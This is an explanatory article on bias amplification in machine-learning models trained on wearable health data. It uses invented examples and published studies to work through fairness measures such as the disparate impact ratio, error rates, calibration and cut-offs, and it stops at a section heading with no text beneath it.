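# Bias amplification in models trained on wearable health data

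## Wearable data and what it means for training to make bias worse

Bias amplification is the tendency of a machine-learning model to predict a larger difference between groups of people than exists in its training data. Wearable health data come from watches, rings and phones, and the groups might be women and men, or people with and without diabetes. Nearly a third of adults in the United States use wearables to follow their health and fitness, according to *(Un)fair devices*, a review of bias in personal sensing by Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2026). Models trained on such data already estimate sleep and warn of disease, and they can set exercise goals.

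The review distinguishes individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly, from group fairness, which means equitable outcomes across predefined groups. Amplification belongs to group fairness because no single user's prediction can show it. It is also harder to notice in sensor data than in photographs. A photograph shows a person's skin tone but a blood-oxygen reading does not, and a change in heart rate could come from alcohol or stress. To find a difference, someone has to know which group each wearer belongs to and deliberately compare the groups.

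### From a signal to a prediction

A watch records acceleration along three axes, typically 20 to 100 times a second, and software infers steps from that record. *Deep longitudinal phenotyping of wearable sensor data reveals independent markers of longevity*, which draws on wrist recordings from about 97,000 people in the UK Biobank health study, counts a step when acceleration peaks above 1.3 times Earth's gravity. The software keeps only the highest peak in each window of about half a second, so that one jolt does not count twice. It then joins steps less than 90 seconds apart into walking bouts and drops any bout with fewer than five steps. The method in *A 'one-size-fits-most' walking recognition method for smartphones, smartwatches, and wearable accelerometers* (2022) also tests for rhythm. It discards every second with too little movement, checks the rest for the frequencies at which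 people usually step, and accepts a stretch as walking only if it passes both tests for long enough. All of these thresholds are choices, and a person who walks slowly or shuffles may fall below them.

Manufacturers choose differently, and *What Is a Step?* suggests this may be why commercial monitors disagree. In *Comparing Step Counting Algorithms for High-Resolution Wrist Accelerometry Data in NHANES 2011-2014*, Koffman, Crainiceanu and Muschelli (2024) ran five algorithms on the same wrist recordings from a national health survey in the United States. The average person took 2,453 steps a day according to one algorithm and 12,169 according to another. The algorithms mostly agreed on who walked more than whom (the median correlation was 0.91), so they differed mainly in the absolute numbers. Those numbers matter when a researcher calls any day above, say, 8,000 steps a "high-activity day",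 because such days would be common under one algorithm and rare under another.

Measuring how many steps people really took requires a second instrument. *The Denario project* (2025) describes a dataset in which 39 people in Oxford wore accelerometers on the wrist and hip for an hour, along with a hip-mounted camera pointed at their feet so that annotators could mark the moment of each heel strike. This would be hard to do for thousands of people over several months, so large studies generally treat the device's own count as the truth.

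To measure heart rate, an optical sensor shines light into the skin and detects the changes in blood volume that come with each beat, a technique called photoplethysmography (PPG). Software finds the pulses and calculates the rate. Developers check the result against another device, often under easy conditions. For example, *SensWear* (2026), which presents an open, ring-shaped sensor platform, compares the ring's resting heart rates with those from an Omron blood-pressure monitor. Sleep tracking uses both movement and heart rate. On the Fitbit and Pixel watches that Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, an algorithm combines these with heart rate variability to sort the night into time awake and light, deep and REM sleep.

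To save battery and storage, these watches keep 34 summaries of each minute, such as average heart rate and number of steps, instead of the raw signal. SensorFM, a Google model trained on data from five million people, takes these summaries as input, and small additional models turn its output into predictions for 35 targets, from cardiovascular risk to mental health. SensorFM is therefore working from other algorithms' estimates, and any errors in those estimates carry over to it.

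Much simpler predictors exist too. For the MyHeart Counts study, Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics*, trained a model that takes a user's step counts for each of the past 48 hours and predicts whether the next day will be a high-activity one, which an app could use to set a personal goal. Training of this sort needs a label for each example, meaning the answer that the model should have given. Here the label comes from the next day's steps. The training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels as closely as it can manage.

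An alert needs one more stage, as Apple (2025) explains in its validation paper for the watch feature that warns of high blood pressure. The watch records a 60-second PPG segment about every two hours while the wearer sits still. A neural network reduces each segment to a set of features. Simpler models, trained on data from people who also used a blood-pressure cuff at home, turn those features into a risk score. The software averages the scores over 30 days and sends a notification if the average is above a threshold, which Apple set to keep false alarms rare.

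### Rates, ratios and cut-offs

The following example uses invented counts to illustrate the vocabulary. Two models, X and Y, predict whether each of 1,200 recorded days was a high-activity day. A majority group contributed 1,000 of the days and a minority group contributed 200. The models perform equally well on the majority group and differ only on the minority group.

| | Majority group, either model | Minority group, model X | Minority group, model Y |
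|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Truly high-activity days | 500 | 80 | 80 |
| High-activity days the model found | 400 | 52 | 52 |
| High-activity days the model missed | 100 | 28 | 28 |
| Low-activity days the model wrongly called high | 100 | 12 | 28 |
| All days the model called high | 500 | 64 | 80 |

The **base rate** is the share of a group's examples that actually have the outcome, which is 50% for the majority and 40% for the minority. The **selection rate** is the share of a group's examples that the model predicts have the outcome. It is 50% for the majority. For the minority, it is 32% under model X and 40% under model Y.

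The **disparate impact ratio**, or DIR, divides the minority's rate by the majority's, and 1 means parity. Yfantidou and colleagues calculate it once from the labels and once from the predictions. In the example, the DIR is 0.8 for the labels (40% over 50%), 0.64 for model X and 0.8 for model Y. A DIR above 1 means the minority gets the outcome more often. The software library Fairlearn has a similar ratio that never exceeds 1, because it always divides the smallest selection rate by the largest.

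Researchers often treat any value between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable, a convention from the "four-fifths rule" in American hiring guidelines. Yfantidou and colleagues adopt the range but add that it depends on context and that not everyone accepts it. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* warns that the rule is very often misused. The range is a judgement about how big a difference is tolerable. It doesn't show whether training changed the difference, since a model can fall outside the range merely by matching its labels.

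The DIR can also worsen while the difference between the two selection rates shrinks. If a stricter model selected 10% of majority days and 7% of minority days, the DIR would drop to 0.7, which looks worse than the labels, but the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to three. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the model widened the difference without either being mistaken.

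The **false negative rate** is the share of actual positives that the model misses. Both models miss 20% of the majority's high-activity days (100 of 500) and 35% of the minority's (28 of 80). The **false positive rate** is the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly flags. It is 20% for the majority, and for the minority it is 10% under model X and about 23% under model Y. Which rate matters more depends on the use. An active person whom the model misses might get a goal that is too easy, which is a nuisance, but a missed case of high blood pressure may go untreated for years.

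Most models first produce a probability, which a **cut-off** then turns into a yes or a no. Lowering the cut-off catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. In Apple's validation study, the feature alerted 241 of the 585 participants who had high blood pressure and 99 of the 1,278 who did not, a false negative rate of 59% and a false positive rate of 8%. A lower cut-off would have changed both rates without changing the model's scores.

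A model's scores are **calibrated** if, among cases given a probability of 0.6, about 60% turn out positive. A model can be calibrated overall but not within each group. For example, if 75% of the minority's days with a score of 0.6 turned out to be high-activity days, the model would be understating that group's activity. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto explain why calibration matters for cut-offs. If each kind of error carries a fixed penalty, the rule with the lowest expected penalty is to flag everyone whose true probability is above one common threshold. Applying that rule to a model's scores only works if a score means the same thing for everyone. People disagree about whether fixed penalties are the right way to think about fairness.

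Even a well-calibrated model can have a selection rate far from the base rate. A model might have so little information that it gives all 200 minority days a score of 0.4. Since 40% of them are high-activity days, it is perfectly calibrated for the group, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it selects none of them.

### Propagation, amplification and unequal error

"The model is biased against women" could now mean at least three things, and discussions of wearables often run them together.

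Saying that training makes bias worse could mean three things. It could mean **propagation**, where the model repeats a difference in the labels, so its predictions differ between groups about as much as the labels do. Model Y does this exactly, with a DIR of 0.8 in both the labels and the predictions. It could also mean **amplification of prediction rates**, where the model enlarges the difference, as Model X does by taking the DIR from 0.8 to 0.64. Or it could mean **unequal error**, where the model is wrong more often for one group than for the other.

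To check for propagation and amplification, a researcher compares the share of positive labels with the share of positive predictions in each group, and doesn't need to know whether each day's prediction was correct. Checking for unequal error requires comparing each prediction with what was true for that person on that day.

The invented models show how much the test on totals and the error rates can disagree. Model Y passes the test on totals perfectly but is wrong on 28% of the minority's days (56 of 200) and 20% of the majority's. Model X fails the test but is wrong on exactly 20% of days in both groups. Researchers who reported only the DIR would prefer model Y, and those who reported only overall accuracy would see no problem with model X.

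*BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated marking of school science answers, uses algebra to explain how this can happen. It measures amplification as the gap between groups in the model's predictions minus the gap in the data. It also points out that a group's selection rate minus its base rate equals its false positives minus its false negatives, with both counted as shares of the whole group. For model X, the minority's false positives are 6% and its false negatives are 14%, so its selection rate is 32%, eight points below its base rate of 40%. For model Y, both are 14%, so the errors cancel in the total, but 28% of the minority still get a wrong prediction.

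The two kinds of claim are related. If the labels are true and a model has the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate in both groups, the DIR of its predictions can't be further from 1 than the DIR of the labels. (With both rates at 20% for both groups, the DIR in the example would rise from 0.8 to 0.88.) Amplification measured by the DIR therefore implies that at least one of the two error rates differs between the groups. It doesn't show which one or by how much, and unequal error rates alone don't show whether there is amplification.

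Unequal error also does not show that training made anything worse. One group's days may be harder to predict, perhaps because its members have less regular routines. A fairer test is to train a separate model on each group and compare the error gap between those models with the gap between groups under one shared model. If the shared model's gap is larger, that is **amplification of error gaps**, and sharing the model is a plausible cause.

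All of this assumes that the true values are known, which is often doubtful with wearables. In medical imaging, *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) measured how well a model outlined tumours, first against biased labels and then against gold-standard ones. The model's disadvantage for younger patients looked 40% larger with the biased labels. Biased labels could as easily make a gap look smaller. Suppose a watch misses a fifth of the steps taken by people with joint problems. A model that reproduced the watch's labels perfectly would have no measured error, and its DIR would indicate only propagation, but some of those users would still get goals that were too low.

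For women and for people with chronic conditions, the questions are which of these patterns researchers have shown in wearable data and what explains them. There are four main possible explanations. Training may magnify differences in base rates. Unequal base rates may make unequal error rates unavoidable for any imperfect model. The bias may arise before training, from who takes part in studies and how well the sensors work on them. Or the groups may really differ in the outcome, in which case a model should reproduce the difference, and only any enlargement of it would need explaining.

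## What the wearable studies measured

The main evidence that training can widen group differences in wearable data comes from *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics*. Yfantidou and colleagues looked for bias at each stage from recruitment to the finished model. They worked mainly with MyHeart Counts, a Stanford University heart health study run through an iPhone app, and used the 4,920 participants who had step data. There was about one woman for every five men. If that ratio held among the participants with step data, they included roughly 820 women and 4,100 men.

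The task was the one already described, predicting high- and low-activity days from 48 hourly step counts, and the measure was the DIR.

### Who recorded less activity

Users with diabetes or joint problems recorded less activity than users without those conditions. Women recorded less than men, though this difference was weaker. Recorded activity also varied with the device and the phone, which makes the other findings harder to interpret. People who often leave their phone on a desk will look less active than they are, and if one group does this more than another, the data will show a difference even if both groups walk the same amount. The labels are also step counts, so they can't be used to tell whether someone walked less or just recorded fewer of their steps.

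Yfantidou and colleagues never define "high activity". This omission matters because the DIR of the labels depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose daily steps average 8,000 in the majority group and 7,000 in the minority group, and both groups have a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 3,000. Only the definition of a high-activity day changes between the rows below.

| A high-activity day has more than | Majority base rate | Minority base rate | DIR of the labels |
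|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | 84% | 75% | 0.89 |
| 8,000 steps | 50% | 37% | 0.74 |
| 12,000 steps | 9% | 5% | 0.52 |

The data would pass the four-fifths rule with a threshold of 5,000 steps and fail it with either of the others. If a high-activity day instead meant a day above the user's own median, every group would have a base rate of about 50% and there would be no difference to propagate. The authors found group differences in the data, so they probably didn't use this last definition, but a reader can't tell which fixed threshold they used or how much another would change the results.

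### What the model did with the differences

Women and users with diabetes, joint problems or hypertension fared worst in the predictions. Yfantidou and colleagues describe the biases against these groups as propagated and in some cases amplified. The distinction matters because the groups did not start with the same level of bias.

| Users | Activity in the data | Model's predictions | What this establishes |
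|---|---|---|---|
| With diabetes | Lower | Away from parity | At least propagation |
| With joint problems | Lower | Away from parity | At least propagation |
| Women | Somewhat lower | Away from parity | At least propagation |
| With hypertension | Near parity | Away from parity | Amplification of prediction rates |

Hypertension is the most informative row. A model that reproduced the labels would have stayed near parity for these users, so the difference in its predictions must have arisen between the labels and the output. For the other groups, some or all of the difference was already in the labels. To tell whether training added to it, a reader has to compare two ratios that are both below 1, and the paper charts the model's ratios without listing the values in the text. The reader can see the direction of the results but can't tell very precisely how much the model widened any one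 gap.

The amplification found for hypertension implies that at least one of the model's two error rates differed between users with and without the condition, although the paper does not report errors by group. In an invented example, 40% of days are high-activity days in both groups. If the model missed 20% of these days and wrongly flagged 20% of the rest among users without hypertension, it would select 44% of their days. If it missed 35% and wrongly flagged 15% among users with hypertension, it would select 35% of their days, and the DIR would be 0.80. Missing more active days or wrongly flagging fewer inactive ones could each lower the ratio alone.

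Yfantidou and colleagues also found intersectional biases, which affect people who belong to two groups at once, such as women with a health condition. Checking each attribute separately can miss these biases. The model might select women at close to the men's rate, and people with diabetes at close to everyone else's, but still select very few women with diabetes. These combined groups can be small, however. If one in ten of the roughly 820 women had diabetes, the group would contain about 80 people, and a test set holding a fifth of the users would include about 16 of them. That is a reason to collect more data, because 16 people are too few to settle much.

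### Personalised models, architectures and the test set

Yfantidou and colleagues retrained the last layer of the shared model separately for each group. In almost every case, these personalised models had DIRs further from parity than the shared model's. This is surprising if the bias comes from forcing a minority to share a model with a much larger majority, and any explanation of the study's results has to account for it.

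As with models X and Y, a worse DIR does not have to mean worse predictions. If users with joint problems really do have fewer high-activity days, a model fitted to them might predict fewer such days and be right more often. Checking this would require the error rates of the shared and personalised models in each group, and comparing those rates could also show whether error gaps were amplified. The paper reports neither model's error rates by group, so its result concerns only prediction rates.

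The study comes closest to a group error rate with its finding that active users with diabetes received only low goals. Taken literally, this means a false negative rate of 100% for those users, since the model recognised none of their active days. This is also the clearest example of harm, because an app meant to encourage exercise would give people with diabetes who walk a lot a target they already exceed. A DIR averaged over everyone with diabetes would hide this, because it mixes active users with inactive ones for whom a low goal may be accurate.

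When Yfantidou and colleagues changed the type of network, the DIR moved by only 0–2%, so the results are unlikely to be a quirk of one design. The small change may also offer some reassurance about random variation between training runs. Neural networks start from random settings, so training the same one twice can give different predictions, and the researchers did not report repeated runs. If this variation had been large, the separately trained networks would probably have differed by more than 2%. But they all learned from the same users and labels, so their agreement can't rule out a problem in either.

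The authors also resampled the test set to parity, which changed the examples used to evaluate the trained model but not the model itself. This is useful because the DIR of a model's predictions depends on the test set as well as the model. If a test set contains an unusually active sample of people with diabetes, the same model will look less biased than it would on a typical sample.

### How firm the result is

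The most serious statistical worry is that the results may depend on which users happened to be in the test set. Yfantidou and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for the model results, and thousands of user-days can make a sample look larger than it is, because one person's days resemble each other. Suppose the test set had 100 users with hypertension, and the model selected 40% of their days and 50% of everyone else's. The DIR would be 0.8. In the extreme case where each person's days were all alike, the 40% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true DIR could be from 0.6 to 1.0.

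This probably overstates the problem. A person's days vary. If the labels and predictions come from the same users, an unusually inactive sample will also lower both ratios, so some of the noise cancels when the ratios are compared. A good remedy would be to resample whole users many times, calculate both ratios each time, and report an interval for the change between them. Until someone does that, the hypertension finding is best treated as a plausible case of amplification whose size is unknown.

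The study also relies on one main task and one main measure. Predicting a high-activity day is a reasonable stand-in for what a goal-setting app does, but it is quite different from detecting an irregular heartbeat, where a doctor or a second instrument provides the label and a missed case does much more harm. The DIR measures how far rates are from equal, and unequal rates are a fault only if equal rates are the right standard.

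### LifeSnaps and MIMIC-III

Yfantidou and colleagues also checked whether the pattern extended to two other datasets. In LifeSnaps, which contains data from 71 people who wore Fitbit watches, they found no significant difference between groups. With so few people, this is weak evidence that the groups are equal. If the 71 divided about evenly into two groups, a study of that size could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. The corresponding figure for women and men in MyHeart Counts is about a tenth of a standard deviation, so LifeSnaps could easily contain a difference like the one in MyHeart Counts without the study detecting it.

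MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, is further from wearable data, although it includes signals such as heart rate. Outcomes there were reportedly even between groups, but the model's predictions differed more. This resembles the hypertension result and, if it holds, shows that the pattern is not limited to iPhone step counts.

A later paper with the same lead author, *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues, 2024), allows a partial check for amplification because it reports death rates by group and the ratios of the models' selection rates. The study compared ordinary supervised training with self-supervised training, in which a network first learns from unlabelled signals. The models were trained on the first 48 hours of about 21,100 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III to predict which patients would die in hospital. The table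 gives the results for the ordinary supervised model.

| Comparison | Death rates in the data | Ratio in the data | Ratio in the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | 13.5% and 13.0% | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Aged 65 and over to under 65 | 16.0% and 9.8% | 1.63 | 1.35 |
| Other languages to English | 17.5% and 9.9% | 1.77 | 1.41 |

Outcomes were nearly even between women and men but clearly not between age groups, which fits poorly with the earlier description of the dataset as a whole. The language figures need some caution because the reported 86.6% share of English speakers would put the overall death rate at about 11%, whereas the figures for sex and for age both imply about 13%.

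The same model exaggerated the small gap between women and men but understated the other gaps, including the large one between older and younger patients. Whether training appears to amplify differences therefore depends on which groups are compared. The narrowing may partly reflect how many patients the model flagged. If it flagged far more people than died, the ratio between groups would tend to move towards 1.

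The death rates describe the whole dataset, while researchers normally calculate a model's ratios on patients held back for testing, so some of the widening for women might come from a mismatch between the two. The published error ratios make it possible to check. The patients whom a model wrongly flags, as a share of their group, equal the selection rate times the share of flagged patients who survived. They also equal the false positive rate times the share of the whole group that survived. Dividing the women's figures by the men's, and using the ratios that Yfantidou and colleagues report, gives:

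1.339 = 1.264 × 1.044 × (men's survival rate ÷ women's survival rate)

The last term therefore comes to about 1.015. If 13% of the men in the test set died, about 14.3% of the women did too, a ratio of 1.10. The model still widened the difference, but from a ratio of 1.10 rather than 1.04. The paper gives no interval for the 1.26 either.

Most of the model's extra predictions of death for women were false alarms. The model missed deaths slightly less often among women than among men (the ratio of false negative rates was 0.93), but among people who survived, it wrongly predicted death about a third more often for women (the ratio of false positive rates was 1.34). The MyHeart Counts results don't include this breakdown of errors.

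The training method mattered a great deal here, whereas architectures differed by only 0–2% in MyHeart Counts. The ratio of selection rates for women and men was 1.16 for the best-performing self-supervised model. When Yfantidou and colleagues froze everything the network had learned from unlabelled data and trained only its final part on the labels, the ratio was 1.92. For language, this frozen version reversed the difference, with a ratio of 0.65, although patients in the "other" group died more often. Comparing architectures evidently covers only a small part of the choices that can affect the DIR.

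The main fairness measure in the 2024 paper would not have revealed any of this. It averages the distance from 1 across several ratios and treats anything under 0.2 as acceptable. A model that understates a real difference can therefore look worse than one that exaggerates a small difference. Reducing a true ratio of 1.63 to 1.35 gives a deviation of 0.35, while raising 1.10 to 1.26 gives only 0.26.

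### Sleep and depression

Yfantidou and colleagues also used two datasets much closer to consumer wearables. One of them, MESA, contains movement and light recordings from 1,817 people during a sleep study. Its labels come from polysomnography, the laboratory method that records brain activity, breathing and other signals overnight, so it is one of the few cases in which the labels do not come from the device. The task was to tell sleep from wakefulness in 30-second stretches.

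The results for each group include the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In MESA, the supervised model's AUROC was almost the same for men (0.831) and women (0.829), but lower for people aged 65 and over (0.813) than for younger people (0.856). The ratios of selection and error rates between groups all lay between about 0.94 and 1.08. The results for men and women are evidence against the idea that models trained on wearable data always treat women differently.

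The published intervals around these scores are too narrow. The overall score is 0.83 with an interval from 0.83 to 0.83, probably because the calculation treats 2.2 million overlapping stretches of sleep from fewer than 2,000 people as separate observations. The difference between the age groups may well be real, but it is more uncertain than the intervals indicate.

GLOBEM is more relevant to chronic conditions because it records whether its 497 participants have a disability, along with their phone use, location, physical activity and sleep. Models used the previous four weeks of data to detect self-reported depression. The best model had an AUROC of only 0.534, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.57, so it may have done no better than chance. Among users with disabilities, who contributed about 7% of the data, the supervised model scored 0.613 and the self-supervised one 0.323, with intervals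 of 0.41 to 0.80 and 0.17 to 0.51. These results can't support a claim about fairness in either direction. The supervised model selected users with disabilities at 0.77 times the rate of others, outside the four-fifths range, but there is little point in asking whether it amplified a difference between the groups when it could hardly predict depression at all.

### Error gaps without a comparison

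Researchers now often add a short subgroup analysis when they present a health model. These analyses can reveal that a model fails badly for one group, but they rarely include the information needed to tell whether training made any bias worse.

*Leveraging machine learning for digital gait analysis in ataxia* (Wegner, Grobe-Einsler and colleagues, 2026) is a related study that used video instead of wearables. It covered people with ataxia, a group of disorders that damage balance and coordination. The best model estimated the score from 0 to 4 that a neurologist had given to a patient's walking. Its typical error (the root mean squared error) was 0.634 points for men and 0.751 for women. Across age groups, the error was lowest for people aged 60 to 82 (0.694) and highest for those aged 19 to 39 (0.744). The researchers concluded that there was no relevant difference in any group.

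The error for women was 18% larger than for men, which seems to deserve more attention. But the analysis covered only 59 men and 60 women, and by a rough calculation a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Even a real gap wouldn't show amplification, since a model trained only on women might make errors just as large. The root mean squared error also ignores the direction of mistakes. If neurologists gave women and men the same average score of 1.9, and the model gave women an average of 2.1 and men 1.7, the model would have created a difference between the sexes, but its root mean squared error could still be the same for both.

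In *Bionic Wearable ECG with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), An, Yuan and colleagues built a model to warn of myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle, from electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. The AUROC was 0.945 for men and 0.942 for women, and they took this as a sign that the model avoids gender bias. It was 0.951 for patients with few other illnesses and slightly lower, at 0.934, for those with many.

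These figures are averages over four datasets, only one of which came from a wearable, a chest patch that 2,847 people wore for 7 to 30 days. The other three are clinical or hospital recordings, so the averages don't show how the groups fared on the patch alone. The paper also needs some caution because its tables give inconsistent figures for how early the warnings come, 18.4 minutes in one place and 180.4 in another.

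A group's AUROC also can't show whether the model selects that group too often, because it depends only on how the model ranks people within the group. If a model added 0.1 to every woman's score, the women's AUROC would stay the same, but more women would cross the cut-off and receive a warning. In the MIMIC-III results, women who survived were about a third more likely to be false alarms than men who survived, although the AUROC was 0.855 for men and 0.821 for women, with overlapping intervals.

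Both teams could make the missing comparison with data they already have. An and colleagues could report, for each group, the share of patients who had ischaemia and the share who received a warning. Wegner and colleagues could report the neurologists' average score next to the model's. These figures would be enough to test for amplification of prediction rates. Testing for amplification of error gaps would be harder, because separate models trained on about 60 people of each sex might perform poorly simply from lack of data.

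## The view that training magnifies differences in base rates

When the inputs leave a lot of doubt, a model can be right more often by exaggerating differences in base rates. In the earlier example, a model with very little information gave every minority day a score of 0.4. If it predicts no high-activity days, it is right 60% of the time. If it picked 40% of the days at random instead, its total would match the base rate, but it would be right only 52% of the time. Because training rewards accuracy, a group with somewhat fewer high-activity days than another can end up with far fewer predicted ones.

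On this view, amplification requires only a difference in base rates and a hard prediction task, not a faulty sensor or a prejudiced label. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out that a classifier that is always right has a gap in selection rates equal to the gap in base rates, so it amplifies nothing. Any amplification therefore comes from prediction errors, and proponents of this view have to explain why those errors widen the gap rather than narrow it.

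### Photographs of people cooking

The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied models that label the activity in a photograph and the gender of the person in it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking photographs used for training, but the trained model labelled the cook as a man only 16% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues made the same comparison for 212 activities in one collection of photographs and 66 kinds of object in another, called MS-COCO. On average, the share of the already more common gender rose by 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 points for objects. The increase was larger where the training data were more lopsided, averaging 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects when one gender made up more than 70% of the examples. The task was also hard, and the activity model got both the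 activity and the participant right only about 24% of the time. Exaggerating a difference should improve a model's accuracy when the initial difference is large and the model is often uncertain, as in this study.

Amplification varied a good deal around these averages, though, with only 46% of the activities showing any, against 66% of the objects. It also added very little accuracy. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the trained models' outputs so that each gender ratio across the whole test set was close to its value in the training data. This cut the average amplification by about 40% for activities and 47% for objects, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points.

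### Which way the bias runs

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found serious faults in this way of measuring amplification. One is that it does not account for the sizes of the groups. Zhao and colleagues treated an object as associated with men if men appeared in more than half of its photographs, so ovens, at 56%, counted as male. But MS-COCO has about 2.5 men for every woman, so men appear with ovens at a rate lower than their share of the dataset, and ovens are associated with women. When the model strengthened that association, the measure recorded a fall in bias.

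The measure also did not separate errors in predicting objects from errors in predicting people's sex. Men's share of the photographs labelled as containing a keyboard rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions because the model labelled too many people near keyboards as men, even though it predicted keyboards too rarely in photographs of men. In a wearable study, only the effect of the group on the predicted outcome matters, because a model of high-activity days predicts activity, not sex.

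Wang and Russakovsky's replacement measures each direction separately. For the effect of the group on the outcome, it is:

BiasAmp = the sum, over every group a and outcome t, of [y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)], divided by (number of groups × number of outcomes)

Δ = P(predicted outcome t, given group a) − P(true outcome t, given group a)

y = 1 if P(group a and outcome t) > P(group a) × P(outcome t), and 0 otherwise

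Δ is the group's selection rate minus its base rate. The term y is 1 if the group has the outcome more often than it would if group and outcome were unrelated, and 0 otherwise. When y is 0, the formula reverses the sign of Δ, so predicting the outcome even less often for a group that already has it less often counts as positive amplification. The division turns the sum into an average.

For model X in the earlier example, the majority has the outcome more often and its selection rate equals its base rate, so it contributes zero. The minority has the outcome less often and its selection rate is eight points below its base rate, so it contributes plus eight points. The average is four points, or 0.04. With two groups and one outcome, the formula always gives half the change in the gap between the groups, so it agrees with the measure Wang and colleagues used for school science answers, apart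 from a factor of two. A later measure, *DPA* (2024), keeps the separate directions but measures how well a second model can predict the outcome from the group, first using the true labels and then using the original model's predictions.

The new measure weakened the evidence from MS-COCO. Wang and Russakovsky trained a network on the same 66 objects and found that gender had an effect of 0.0009 on the predicted object, with a margin of error of 0.0017, so the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The number is small partly because most objects are rare. The effect of the object on the predicted gender was 0.027.

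They also found that the original model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Choosing a cut-off that gave the right total reduced bias amplification for objects from 0.040 to 0.001 on Zhao and colleagues' own measure, a bigger improvement than the original correction achieved. Most of the original result for objects therefore came from one badly placed cut-off in recognising gender. The recalculation did not cover activities such as cooking.

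Any such measure also depends on what counts as the true rate. Wang and Russakovsky compared a language model's predicted occupations and pronouns with several baselines. For the same outputs, the effect of occupation on the predicted pronoun was 0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", and −0.125 against the actual make-up of the American workforce. Biased labels create a related problem. When *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* trained a tumour-outlining model on biased labels, the age gap grew and the DIR fell to 0.79, even though the training set was balanced by age.

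### What a cut-off does to calibrated scores

A cut-off can widen a gap between groups even when nothing is wrong with the scores. In an invented example, a model gives each day a calibrated probability of being a high-activity day, and an app labels the day high-activity if the probability is above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with the higher score | 50%, scored 0.6 | 20%, scored 0.6 | |
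| Days with the lower score | 50%, scored 0.4 | 80%, scored 0.3 | |
| Base rate | 50% | 36% | 0.72 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 0.40 |

Because the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, which is (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.50 for group A and (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.36 for group B. The cut-off then rounds every score to 1 or 0. In group A, rounding up adds 0.4 on half the days and rounding down removes 0.4 on the other half, so the total stays the same. In group B, rounding up adds 0.4 on only 20% of days, or 8 percentage points, while rounding down removes 0.3 on 80% of days, or 24 points. Group B's selection rate is therefore 16 points below its base rate, and the model misses a larger share of group B's high-activity days than of group A's.

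The amplification is 0.08 by Wang and Russakovsky's measure. Training did not directly cause it. If the app displayed probabilities instead of a yes or no, it would reproduce the difference in the labels without amplifying it.

Moving the cut-off can reduce the disparity or make it much worse. At 0.25, the app would label every day in both groups high-activity, and the DIR would be 1. At 0.35, it would label all of group A's days high-activity but only 20% of group B's, for a DIR of 0.20. Matching the overall total, which worked well for MS-COCO, would not help here. If the groups were the same size, 43% of all days would be high-activity, but only 35% have scores above 0.5. The days with the next-highest scores are all in group A, so making up the difference would raise group A's selection rate to 66% and leave group B's at 20%.

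*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the gap in decisions between two groups can differ from the gap in their average scores by almost 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one group's scores are all just above 0.5 and the other's are all just below, the decisions separate the groups completely although the scores hardly differ. If both groups' scores are all well above 0.5, the groups get the same decisions even if their scores differ greatly. No fixed correction factor can convert one gap into the other, so making the average scores more equal may not make the decisions more equal.

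How much a cut-off widens a gap depends on how informative the inputs are. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked this out for the most accurate classifier possible, assuming that each input follows a bell curve and that the inputs are independent of one another within each class. If p is the share of cases with the more common outcome, the classifier over-predicts that outcome by:

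1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

Here D is the distance between the typical inputs for the two outcomes, in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If p is 75%, the best classifier predicts the more common outcome about 99% of the time when D is 0.5 and about 79% of the time when D is 2.

The formula describes one population, but we can apply it to two groups separately. The table shows the results for base rates of 50% and 36%, assuming that each group gets the best classifier for its own data.

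| Strength of the signal (D) | Accuracy in group A | Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 50% | 12% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 69% | 50% | 26% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 84% | 50% | 34% | 0.68 |
| Perfect information | 100% | 50% | 36% | 0.72 |

This is probably the best argument for the view. The labels are identical in every row, and the amplification grows as the task gets harder. Removing the amplification would reduce accuracy, because each classifier is already the most accurate one available. Leino and colleagues found roughly the predicted pattern in real datasets. In a diabetes dataset, 66% of cases belonged to the larger class, but the classifier assigned about 74% to it.

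However, differences in base rates can't explain every gap in selection rates. If both groups had a base rate of 36%, but D were 2 in one and 0.5 in the other, the same formula would give selection rates of 34% and 12%. This gap would arise because the inputs are less informative for the second group.

### Two results from the same court records

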